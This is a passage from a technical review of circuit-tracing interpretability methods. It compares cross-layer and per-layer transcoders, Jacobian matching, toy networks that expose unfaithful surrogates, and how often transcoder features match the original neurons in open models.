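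They also tested whether a graph is better than simpler methods for choosing which features to change. FLUX often ignores an unusual colour in a prompt, for example by drawing a red stop sign when the prompt asks for a white one. The researchers suppressed a feature for red and three others, choosing the three either from the graph or by how often each was active alongside the red feature.

| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
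|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 1% |
| Red feature only | 56% | 0% |
| Red feature and three that are active with it | 77% | 22% |
| Red feature and three from the graph | 82% | 14% |

The last two rows did not differ statistically significantly in colour. The graph's main advantage was that it destroyed fewer objects, but these figures rely on one person's labels. When a vision-language model labelled the same images, that advantage shrank from 7.9 to 2.5 percentage points and was no longer significant.

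### What frozen attention hides

With the attention patterns frozen, the graph shows what information moves between positions but not why the model attended to those positions. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally" because some attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. The graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" made the output "Sally" more likely, and omits the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt" that caused the model to copy it.

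A multiple-choice question shows a similar gap. Haiku was asked when the Second World War ended and correctly answered "B", the option for 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature that is active on tokens after "(b)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers then found three features that are active on correct options, and interventions confirmed that these were important. The researchers suspect that these features draw attention to the correct option, an effect that the graph cannot represent.

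The standard interventions miss these effects too, because they also freeze the attention patterns. In the full replacement model, the patterns can change, but the original attention layers compute them, so that computation remains unexplained.

In principle, features can explain attention patterns too. A head's score for how strongly position i should draw on position j is, leaving out scaling,

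score(i, j) = (Q·hᵢ)·(K·hⱼ)

where Q and K are matrices and h is the residual stream at each position. If each stream is a sum of feature outputs, the score is a sum over pairs, with one feature from each position. In the "Aunt Sally" text, an important pair might combine "the current word is Aunt" at the last position with "the previous word was Aunt" at "Sally".

The number of feature pairs is a practical problem. With 100 features at each position, one head has 10,000 pairs for every two positions. Several heads may also perform a function together, so explaining each one separately could be misleading. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that an interpretable replacement for the attention layers might make the problem easier.

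The joint report introduced by Lindsey and colleagues describes a more recent extension that adds attention computations to attribution graphs, but nobody had yet reproduced it on open models. Mazur and colleagues still froze attention in 2026, so their graphs show that text features influence image features but not why the image attended to those words.

The graphs also omit inactive features, though a feature's inactivity can be part of the explanation. In Haiku, "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question, a researcher may need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found such cases by comparing prompts about a known person, such as Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, "Michael Batkin".

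### The greater-than circuit in GPT-2

Researchers can check a surrogate's account by testing it on a computation already studied by other means. For example, given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small has to complete the second year with a number above 11. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien found MLP neurons that lower the scores of years before the starting year and raise the scores of later years. Dunefsky and colleagues later studied the same circuit with per-layer transcoders.

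In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire applied a CLT with about 590,000 features to this task. It drew an attribution graph for the 1711 prompt, selected the most influential features, and measured how each one changed the scores of possible end years as the starting year varied.

Several features were clearly relevant, but they did not divide the task as the neurons did:

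- One of the most influential features favoured end years above about 60, almost regardless of the starting year. It could promote 62 even when the starting year was 90.
- Another affected the scores only for starting years between 6 and 14, and mainly promoted end years from 10 to 30.
- A third had an effect only when the starting year was 11.
- A fourth promoted small numbers, which seems to work against the task.
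- One favoured even end years after odd starting years. In ordinary text, it was active before the second half of contrasting pairs such as "pros and cons".

Reading the texts that activated a feature could also mislead. The first feature was most active just before the later years in a passage, which suggested a comparison between years, but its effect on the scores hardly depended on the starting year.

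Some of these differences may come from the experiment's design. Goodfire selected features using only the 1711 prompt, whereas the study of neurons combined many prompts, which may explain why some of Goodfire's features were so specific to 11. The measurement also suits neurons and per-layer transcoders better than CLTs. Each neuron or per-layer transcoder feature writes a single vector, so its direct effect on a year's score is one dot product. A CLT feature can write a different vector at every later layer, so Goodfire had to add these vectors together first.

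Goodfire compared its CLT with neurons and not with per-layer transcoders, so the results do not show whether the differences arose because features could write across layers. They may instead have arisen because sparse features in general tend to split a continuous calculation into separate cases. Lindsey and colleagues' joint report describes this problem in models that are adding numbers. Other research suggests that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometric operations, but attribution graphs show features for particular combinations of digits instead. The report describes this as transcoders "shattering" a geometric structure, because their training rewards them for preserving information but not its shape.

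## Surrogates that give the right output by different steps

The greater-than experiment didn't show whether the CLT had misdescribed GPT-2's calculation or had described it correctly but divided it into unfamiliar steps, because nobody has a complete description of what GPT-2 does. In small networks with a known mechanism, a researcher can compare the surrogate's steps directly with the real ones.

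### A transcoder that memorizes an input

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, used a layer that takes the absolute value of each number in its input. Two ReLU neurons per coordinate do this exactly:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

For example, if xᵢ is −0.4, the neurons output 0 and 0.4, which add up to 0.4. Each training input was a list of numbers, some zero and the rest drawn at random between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these inputs with a sparsity penalty learned almost exactly the same neurons.

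Olah then made one input appear again and again, in one case as 5 percent of the training data. This input was p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder now learned an extra feature that recognised p and produced p:

y gains p × ReLU(λ(p·x) − b)

For example, suppose λ = 2 and b = 5. When the input is p, p·x is 3, so the feature's activation is 2 × 3 − 5 = 1 and it outputs (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), which is correct. When the input starts (0.8, 0.9, 0.7), p·x is only 2.4, so the feature is off. The features for the first three coordinates had also shifted slightly, so they stayed off at p.

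The transcoder has memorized p, but the original layer does not treat p as special. A researcher who read the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the layer had memorized p.

This error occurs only if the transcoder's training data contains a repeated input and its training rewards sparsity. The datapoint feature reduces the number of active features at p from three to one, which lowers the sparsity penalty every time p comes up. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, and found that the product of the two determined how much the transcoder memorized. Both conditions are normal for language models, whose training text contains many copies of famous passages and legal boilerplate. Language models do memorize some of that text, so a memorizing feature sometimes describes the model accurately.

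A small change to the input reveals the error, which the output at p does not. If the first coordinate rises from 1 to 1.1, the first three coordinates of the original layer's output become (1.1, 1, 1). The datapoint feature's activation rises to 2 × 3.1 − 5 = 1.2, so that feature alone gives (1.2, 1.2, 1.2) for those coordinates.

### Matching derivatives as well as outputs

The Jacobian contains exactly this information. At p, the original layer's Jacobian for the first three coordinates has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because each output depends only on its own input. The datapoint feature's Jacobian has a 2 in all nine places. Olah's remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the squared difference to the training loss:

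‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

Here the Jacobians differ by 1 in three entries and by 2 in the other six, so the penalty is 3 × 1 + 6 × 4 = 27, although the output error is zero. Calculating full Jacobians for a large layer would take an enormous amount of computation. Multiplying both Jacobians by the same random vector and comparing the results takes little computation and gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant.

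In the toy problem, Jacobian matching removed the datapoint feature. The features for the three coordinates remained slightly distorted.

However, a transcoder can partly avoid a penalty on activations by using features with large weights that are barely above their thresholds. These features can correct the Jacobian while adding almost nothing to the penalty, because the slope of a ReLU feature depends on its weights, but its activation also depends on its threshold. For example, ReLU(100x − 99.99) has a slope of 100 at x = 1 but an activation of only 0.01. The tanh penalty reduces this problem.

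Olah also doubts that a perfect match is desirable in a real model. Suppose a layer computes one concept using ten neurons, each of which also helps with other concepts. The Jacobian should then have one large component for the active concept and nine small ones caused by the shared neurons. A transcoder that reproduced all ten components would also copy this interference.

The note is explicitly preliminary and tests the remedy only on toy problems, but measurements on real models suggest that there is room for improvement. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined six transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models. It also tested sparse selections of the original MLP layers' own neurons. In late layers, the transcoders' Jacobians were less similar to those of the original layers than the sparse selections' Jacobians were. The gap was 0.1 to 0.2 in cosine similarity, so sparsity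 alone doesn't explain the transcoders' mismatch.

A transcoder can also miss a sparse mechanism that the network has. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a transformer in which each MLP output is a sum of a few known vectors, one per active neuron. The cosine similarity between each of these vectors and the closest transcoder feature averaged 0.709, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. For the closest SAE feature, the average was 0.465.

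### Two steps that become one

A CLT can go wrong in another way, because its features write to several layers. Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, set the weights of a small network by hand so that it computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false. XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first MLP layer has four neurons:

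e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and if they are equal, both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The sum therefore reaches 2 only when both XORs are true. Two inputs show how it works:

| a, b, c, d | e | f | g | h | i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
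| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | ReLU(2 − 1) = 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ReLU(1 − 1) = 0 |

All nine values have separate directions in the residual stream, so a researcher can delete any of them without touching the others.

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reconstructed both layers' outputs perfectly but never activated a second-layer feature. It used eight first-layer features, with about two active at a time. Four each detected one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and wrote the outputs of both layers. The other four detected when one of the XORs was false and cancelled the corresponding values.

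A simplified version of this lookup table shows how one layer can replace two:

i = ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3) + ReLU(b − a + c − d − 3) + ReLU(b − a − c + d − 3)

For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), the first term is 4 − 3 = 1 and the others are zero. For (1, −1, 1, 1), every term is zero. The formula gives the right output for all 16 inputs without using e, f, g or h.

In the original network, the second layer depends on those four values. If a researcher deletes e and g after the first layer on the input (1, −1, 1, −1), the final neuron gives ReLU(0 − 1) = 0, but the lookup table still gives 1. The network and the table can also give different outputs on inputs outside the training set. For (2, −1, 1, 1), the network gives e = 2, so i = 1, while the table gives 0.

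Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network also reconstructed it perfectly. They recovered both steps, since the transcoder for the second layer read only from e, f, g and h.

### Why matching every layer did not prevent this

Olah had argued that such divergence has limits, because a transcoder must reproduce the original's state after every layer and has only one nonlinear operation to do it with. He compared this to two programs that sort a list. They may work quite differently, but if their memory has to match after every step, they are probably the same program. For example, a program that swaps neighbours turns (3, 2, 1) into (2, 3, 1), then (2, 1, 3), then (1, 2, 3). A program that swaps the smallest number with the first reaches (1, 2, 3) in one step, so only the intermediate steps distinguish the two. Ameisen and colleagues hope that training their CLT to match every layer's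 output will limit divergence in a similar way.

The argument is stronger for per-layer transcoders than for CLTs, because a per-layer transcoder's only input is the state that reaches its layer. The CLT in the XOR experiment matched the original network's state after both layers without computing the second state from the first. Similarly, a sorting program could display the correct list after every step while calculating each one from the unsorted list. Matching the states constrains a surrogate's output at each layer, but not which inputs it computes that output from.

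Jacobian matching would not necessarily detect the collapse either. When both XORs are true, the original network's final value simplifies to a sum such as a − b + c − d − 3, which is also the active term of the lookup table, so the derivatives of the final output with respect to the first inputs are identical. The difference appears only when the second layer is compared on its own, where the original responds to e, f, g and h and the CLT has no active features. Olah argues for Jacobian matching only for single layers.

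Lange argues that a CLT with only first-layer features cannot be faithful to this network, however well it reconstructs the outputs, because the real circuit has two steps.

### Why the sparsity penalty rewards the shortcut

The CLT's penalty for a feature depends on the length of the single vector formed by concatenating its decoder vectors. If a feature already writes a vector of length 1 to one layer, writing another of the same length to a second layer raises the combined length from 1 to √2, or 1.41. The tanh in the penalty shrinks the difference further. If the penalty with one vector is tanh(2) = 0.96, the penalty with both is tanh(2.83) = 0.99. A separate feature in the second layer would add another 0.96, about 33 times as much as the extra vector adds. TopK versions limit the number of active features instead, so extra decoder vectors don't count toward the limit.

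A shortcut can incur a smaller penalty even if it needs far more features, because the penalty counts only the active ones. For example, an expression with ten XORs joined by AND takes 21 neurons in the two-layer design, while a lookup table needs a separate entry for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 inputs that make the expression true. On any one of those inputs, however, the two-layer design has 11 active neurons, and the lookup table could have just one active feature.

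The lookup table has to fit within the CLT's limited number of features, so a CLT can memorize common combinations but has to represent rarer ones by combining reusable parts. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that lookup tables may be infeasible for calculations with many more possible inputs than their 16. The toy network proves that the training objective permits the collapse and can favour it, but not how often it happens in a language model.

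### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma

If CLTs move computation into early features, early layers should have more active features than late ones. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and otherwise similar settings. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. Both were trained on the same model, so the model's activations alone cannot explain the difference.

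This fits the prediction, but it would also occur if the CLT worked as intended and merged repeated features into one early feature. Later layers would then have fewer active features even though no step was missing.

The pattern also varies between models. In Zhuo and colleagues' CLTs for Qwen3-8B, the middle layers had the most active features, including in the version with JumpReLU (the activation function used for GPT-2), which had 1.35 to 28.49 active features per layer. From layer 5 to layer 27, their own method gave more features to layers that were harder to reconstruct (a correlation of 0.85). But the first layers got more than their difficulty would suggest, such as 13.8 in layer 3. Like Lange and colleagues, they explain this by saying that early features can write to later layers with little penalty. One of the teams in the joint report introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath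 also found that the number of features generally rose through the model and dropped sharply in the last few layers. The low penalty on decoder vectors seems to influence where features go, but it doesn't always put most of them in the early layers.

In a second test, Lange and colleagues used attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B. Over several dozen prompts, they added up the positive contributions to the top answer from features in each layer. The total grew roughly in proportion to depth with per-layer transcoders, but nearly all of it came from the first two layers with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT).

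The contrast is striking but harder to interpret than the GPT-2 result. An edge from a CLT feature includes everything the feature writes at later layers, so early features can contribute directly to the answer by design. The two kinds of surrogate also come from different projects, so some of the difference may come from how each was trained.

### Two accounts of the MIT license

The most specific evidence comes from Lange and colleagues, who studied how Gemma 2 2B correctly predicts a single word, "sell". The word ends the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" in the MIT license, a standard text attached to free software.

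In the account given by per-layer transcoders, the model combines memory and grammar. One group of late features promoted forms of the word "sell", including "sold" and "selling". Another group, active on lists of present-tense verbs, promoted verbs in that form. Together they made "sell" almost certain. In this account, general circuits produce most of the prediction, and a few features specific to the license correct it.

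The CLT also had features for forms of "sell" and for the commas in this list of verbs. But these were connected mainly to first- and second-layer features that represented individual tokens or were active on almost any text. The researchers found no counterpart to the present-tense features. The CLT's account suggests that the model has simply memorized the phrase.

Outside the license, the present-tense features were active at the expected place in 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling". On an invented license, suppression also moved predictions towards words such as "publishing" and "licensing". This is good evidence that the direction these features write influences verb forms in Gemma, and that the CLT's account is incomplete.

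It is weaker evidence about why the CLT lacked the feature. The cause may have been that the CLT was too small or poorly trained, rather than that its penalty favoured early features. The present-tense features also missed nine of the 20 lists, so their description is incomplete. Lange and colleagues accept that the CLT might be right and that the per-layer transcoders might have added an intermediate step the original model does not use. They call their evidence from language models preliminary.

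The license is also the kind of heavily repeated text on which Olah's transcoder learned a datapoint feature. If the surrogate memorized the license, the model could therefore seem to rely on memory more than it does. Both kinds of transcoder carry this risk, but a CLT feature that activates on the passage in an early layer can also supply the outputs of every later layer.

### The case for merging layers

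Treating every layer as a separate step can also mislead. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* that a model with more layers than it needs for a calculation may spread one step over two layers. Because both layers add to the same residual stream, they can work almost in parallel, each computing part of the same feature. Per-layer surrogates would represent this single step as two.

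Merging also makes circuits much smaller. In a hypothetical example from the same paper, two concepts persist through five layers, and the model combines them into a third that is present in the last three. Describing each layer separately takes 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features, with arrows linking each concept's copies from layer to layer. A surrogate that merges each concept's copies across layers needs three features. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues already warned that this simpler causal account would probably differ from how the model computes its output.

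Long chains also break easily, because a single missing feature interrupts them. Ameisen and colleagues list a lower risk of such breaks as one benefit of CLTs.

A feature's decoder vectors record what several layers output together, but not whether one layer's output caused another's. For example, suppose a feature writes to the MLP outputs of layers 2 and 3. In the original model, layer 3's output may be partly a response to layer 2's. If a researcher adds both vectors to the running model, layer 3 responds to the first addition and then receives the second, so the effect counts twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this in their interventions by fixing the affected MLP outputs at values they calculate beforehand.

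Despite shortcuts, attribution graphs can still show some intermediate steps, such as a model going from Dallas to Texas and then to its capital, Austin. Per-layer transcoders are also not clearly more mechanistically faithful overall than cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). In tests that perturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way, per-layer transcoders had lower error than CLTs one layer later, but the largest ones accumulated error slightly faster over several more layers. These averages could still hide large failures on particular circuits.

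### Changing the penalty

The most direct remedy Lange and colleagues propose is to penalize each layer separately, by adding the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors instead of measuring them as one long vector. A feature with a decoder vector of length 1 for each of nine layers would then have a total length of 9 rather than √9 = 3. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues had used the summed version, without the tanh, in their 2024 experiments, but they noted that treating the vectors as one long vector gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the total number of active features.

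Jakob Hansen, who trained CLTs for Qwen3 models, briefly tried the summed version. The distribution of active features across layers hardly changed, but decoder vector lengths and activation strengths varied more, which made the tanh harder to calibrate.

The tanh in the penalty may explain the result. The table gives the penalty assuming that each decoder vector has length 1 and that a feature that writes to one layer has a penalty of tanh(2).

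| Layers written to | One feature, combined length | One feature, summed lengths | A separate feature for each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.93 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 8.68 |

When a feature is strongly active, its penalty is already near the maximum of 1, so writing to more layers adds almost nothing under either rule. Summing makes more difference for weak activations. If writing to one layer gives a penalty of tanh(0.1) = 0.10, writing to nine gives 0.29 with the combined length and 0.72 with summed lengths, while nine separate features give 0.90. Hansen suggests that also penalizing the decoder vectors directly might help. His test measured only how features were distributed, so it doesn't show whether the summed version recovered more of the model's steps.

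Lange and colleagues mention other options they had not tested. Training could penalize uneven numbers of features across layers, though this might force features into layers that do very little. It could also reward features whose activity follows that of the neurons in each layer, which would tie the surrogate more closely to the model's internal states.

### How many layers one surrogate should span

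Another proposal is to let each feature write only to nearby layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers would reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400. It would also prevent a feature in the first layer from writing an answer directly to the last layer. But the two steps in the XOR network are in adjacent layers, so any limit above one would still allow the CLT to merge them.

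Reconstruction error doesn't identify a natural limit on a feature's range. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues studied crosscoders, which are related to the CLT but can read from several layers as well as write to them. They restricted the features to windows of different widths in an 18-layer model. The loss improved steadily as the window widened, without levelling off, and the improvement was about what the extra computation would be expected to give. The joint report also lists restricting a feature's range as an open question, but mainly as a way to save computation.

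A surrogate should cover all the layers that jointly perform one step and stop before a layer that uses the result. The number of layers this takes can differ between features in the same model, so no single number is right for the whole network. Ameisen and colleagues found that most cross-layer transcoder (CLT) features fall between writing mainly to one or a few layers and writing strongly through to the last layer.

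Lange and colleagues suggest a test for whether two layers belong together. A researcher blocks the earlier layer's contribution from reaching the later layer, but leaves it in the stream for the rest of the model. If the layers work in parallel, the model should still give the right output. If the later layer needs the earlier one's result, as in the XOR network, the output should be wrong. The test is easy in the XOR network because every value has its own direction. In a language model, directions overlap, so blocking one concept may disturb others.

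Until such tests are practical, the choice of span depends on what a researcher wants to know. A CLT's shorter graph is useful for finding which parts of a prompt influence an answer. Per-layer transcoders are safer for finding out whether a model works out a sum or recalls the result, because a CLT can skip the intermediate steps. They still need checking, since Olah's transcoder replaced only one layer and learned a memory that the layer did not have.

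## Which parts of a transcoder correspond to the model's own neurons

We don't know the true steps of a language model's computation, but we know that an MLP layer computes its output with neurons. A transcoder feature that matches a neuron therefore corresponds to something in the original model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, by Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski, looks for such matches in 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion weights.

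### Splitting a neuron by sign

These models have gated MLP layers, in which each neuron reads the input x along two directions, called gate and up, and multiplies the results:

neuron = σ(gate·x) × (up·x)

σ is close to zero for negative numbers and close to its input for large positive ones. A neuron is therefore strongly active mainly when gate·x is large and positive, but up·x can have either sign. For example, if gate is (1, 0) and up is (0, 1), the input (3, 3) gives an activation of about 3 × 3 = 9, and the input (3, −3) gives about −9. These inputs are at right angles to each other, so the same neuron responds to two different patterns.

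Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for positive activations and one for negative. One unit's encoder lies along gate + up, and the other's lies along gate − up. Both units write the neuron's output vector, but with opposite signs. An MLP layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons, which makes 20,480 units.

A neuron feature is a transcoder feature whose encoder and decoder both closely match those of a single neuron. The usual threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.6 or 0.7 (0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees). In most of the transcoders, the matching features form a distinct cluster, though the best threshold for separating it from the rest varies between 0.6 and 0.9.

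Neuron features also activate in similar places to their neurons. A neuron's activation strength predicted whether its feature was active, with a median AUROC of at least 0.977, where 1 is perfect. But the features are more selective. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a typical neuron feature was active about a third as often as its neuron ranked among the layer's 32 most active neurons.

### Neuron features by depth

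Few transcoder features are neuron features, but on average neuron features are active more than ten times as often as the others. The table uses a threshold of 0.7 and gives percentages averaged over the first and second halves of each model. The sparser versions have fewer active features per token than the denser ones.

| Model | Share of all features, late half | Share of active features, early half | Share of active features, late half |
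|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, sparser | 3.6 | 27 | 48 |
| Gemma 3 1B, denser | 6.7 | 46 | 52 |
| Gemma 3 4B, sparser | 7.2 | 22 | 53 |
| Gemma 3 4B, denser | 11.2 | 41 | 59 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.7 | 12 | 43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.7 | 22 | 55 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8 | 26 | 14 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 7.1 | 39 | 51 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 7.9 | 42 | 52 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 9.4 | 46 | 55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.1 | 24 | 34 |
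| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.2 | 10 | 25 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.7 | 43 | 35 |

In the late half of the layers, neuron features account for more than half of feature activations in seven of the 13 transcoders. Their share is higher there than in the early half for all but Qwen 3 1.7B and Gemma 2 2B. Averaging over half a model hides part of the change. In Gemma 3 4B, the share rises from near zero in the earliest layers to over 50 percent from the middle onwards.

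The share of all features that match a unit grows with model size in Gemma 3, mostly because larger models have more units to match. The number of units rises from about 14,000 in the 1B model to 43,000 in the 27B model, while the transcoders all have about 262,000 features per layer.

Attribution graphs show a similar pattern. In the last third of the layers, neuron features make up at least 40 percent of the feature nodes for nearly every transcoder tested, and the share stays about the same when the graph is pruned to its most influential nodes. In the first third, the share is at most 33 percent and usually falls with stricter pruning.

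### Comparing Jacobians

A feature that matches no single neuron could still describe the layer well, for example by combining several neurons that work together. A researcher can check this using the MLP layer's Jacobian. Each active transcoder feature adds one matrix to the transcoder's Jacobian, the outer product of its decoder and encoder vectors, so the researcher can sum the matrices for any group of features and compare the total with the MLP layer's Jacobian.

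In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's full Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the layer's own. Neuron features alone gave the same similarity, and all the other features together gave about 0.05. The result was similar in other layers and in all six Gemma transcoders tested, except in the last few layers, where the other features matched better.

A feature that copies a neuron has an advantage in this test, because the layer's Jacobian is a sum over neurons. Features that each combined several neurons correctly could also add up to the right Jacobian, but the non-neuron features did not. The test covers only very small changes to the input, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not check whether the transcoders respond correctly to larger interventions.

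### Retraining from another random start

If a feature reflects the structure of the model, training should find it again from different random starting weights. SAE training often fails to do so. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on the same MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent of their features.

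Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They counted a feature as recurring if the other transcoder in the pair had a feature whose encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with its own.

| Features in the transcoder | Recurring features | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 |
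| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

In a transcoder with 256,000 features, 89 percent of neuron features recurred, compared with about 3 percent of the others. Quadrupling the number of features to a million added only 1,600 recurring ones.

The contrast was much weaker for transcoders that used JumpReLU. At the same size, they had about 13,000 neuron features but 67,000 recurring ones, so at least four fifths of the recurring features did not match a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain these features, which leaves a large gap in the evidence because most of the open transcoders in their comparison use JumpReLU, as do Anthropic's CLTs.

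A feature that does not recur can still be meaningful. Suppose one training run represents three related concepts with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another run learns a feature along (1, 1, 1). Its cosine similarity with each of the three is 1 ÷ √3 = 0.58, so it does not count as recurring, even though it lies in the space they span. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of this in SAEs. Features that did not recur had little effect individually and mostly responded to surface details of the text, but they reflected low-dimensional structure that did recur.

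### How far features move during training

A feature can also keep part of its random initialization. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 features, the median cosine similarity between a feature's trained encoder and its starting direction was near zero for neuron features and 0.48 for the others. Two random directions in 2,560 dimensions typically have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so the other features had kept much of their random start.

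JumpReLU again differed, with most of its active features moving far from their starting directions, whether or not they matched a neuron.

In a transcoder with 256,000 features, starting the encoders at neuron directions instead of random ones raised the share of features whose encoders had a similarity above 0.5 with a neuron from 11 to 92 percent. In a comparison with 32 active features, this change raised FVU only from 0.195 to 0.209 and lowered KL divergence from 1.29 to 1.16. Very different sets of features can therefore imitate the same layer about equally well. But encoders that start at neuron directions may match neurons only because training never moved them away, so similarity to neurons is better evidence when the starting weights were random.

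### Readable features that match no neuron

A readable feature is active on texts that have something in common, whereas the Jacobian depends on how changes in the layer's input change its output. A transcoder can detect a recognisable phrase and produce roughly the layer's output there, even if the layer has no separate unit for that phrase.

Transcoder features differ most clearly from neurons in how they respond to two-word phrases such as "social security". For each of 1,500 common phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski chose one transcoder feature and one neuron from the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, in each case the one that best distinguished texts containing the phrase from texts containing only one of its words. The text that activated the chosen unit most contained the phrase for 75.6 percent of the transcoder features and for none of the neurons.

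The neurons still carried the information. In layer 0, a classifier using one neuron had an average AUROC of 0.891, and one using eight neurons reached 0.991, close to the transcoder's 0.996. The model can therefore represent a phrase through a combination of neurons that each also respond to other things.

How a transcoder is trained also affects whether it has phrase features. In Qwen 3 4B, the chosen feature's top text contained the phrase 21.7 percent of the time for a transcoder trained to work at several sizes at once, and 2.6 percent of the time for an ordinary TopK transcoder. The two transcoders distinguished the phrases about equally well.

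On a broader set of 113 classification tasks, including sentiment, programming languages and toxicity, the best single neuron beat the best transcoder feature on average in every model tested. In a separate test, a language model had to match a new text to one of two neurons or features. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the examples came from their strongest activations, but worse when weaker activations were included. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) had also found neurons competitive with learned features on standard tests.

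Some transcoder features seem to combine neurons usefully. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 respond. One is also active on words such as "transparent", another on colours in general, and the third on similar-sounding words such as "Teddy". In one TopK transcoder, the strongest examples for one feature were all of "red". A weighted sum of four neurons matched that feature's decoder with a cosine similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the closest single neuron. This is one hand-picked case, but it shows that a feature can fail to match a single neuron because it separates meanings that the neuron mixes.

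An experiment on addition in Llama 3.1 8B suggests that features with only a weak match to neurons can also affect the answer. Earlier research had traced addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features in an open transcoder that write in the same directions. Removing the 63 features that closely matched neurons lowered accuracy from 94.3 to 75.2 percent, and removing all 87 lowered it to 30.6 percent. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski interpret them as products of incomplete training. But the extra drop of 45 points suggests that these 24 matter once the other 63 are gone.

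### Pruned neurons as a surrogate

The model's own neurons can also form a surrogate. For each token, a researcher keeps the k most strongly active neurons in a layer, sets the rest to zero, and passes the result through the layer's original output matrix. This pruned layer is sparse like a transcoder, but every unit in it comes from the original model.

Ameisen and colleagues tried a version of this in 2025, setting neurons below a cutoff to zero. CLTs and per-layer transcoders did substantially better than these neurons on reconstruction error, readability and agreement with the model's top token. Shabalin and Piotrowski got a similar result at first. In Gemma 3 4B, pruned neurons had a high KL divergence, and their FVU was above 1, which means their reconstruction error was worse than that of always outputting the layer's average.

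They then added a trained linear correction to each pruned output y:

ŷ = W·y + b

Training started with W as the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and minimised both the local error and the KL divergence from the original model. The pruned neurons now had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders, though still a much higher FVU. The same reversal occurred in other models. Adding a skip connection from the layer's input reduced FVU further but did not improve KL divergence.

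Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct does not affect the model's behaviour. This is plausible because a few high-variance directions can dominate FVU, as they did in GPT-2. The correction also receives only the outputs of the kept neurons, so those neurons must carry most of the information later layers need.

But the comparison favours the neurons, because their correction was trained to lower KL divergence, while the transcoders were trained mainly on local error. Similar fine-tuning lowered KL divergence for the GPT-2 transcoders in the joint report on circuit tracing. Giving the transcoders the same correction and training would show how much of the neurons' advantage comes from the neurons themselves. The correction is also hard to interpret. In Gemma 3 4B, W has 2,560 × 2,560 entries, about 6.6 million per layer, and it changes what every neuron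 writes.

### Tracing circuits through neurons

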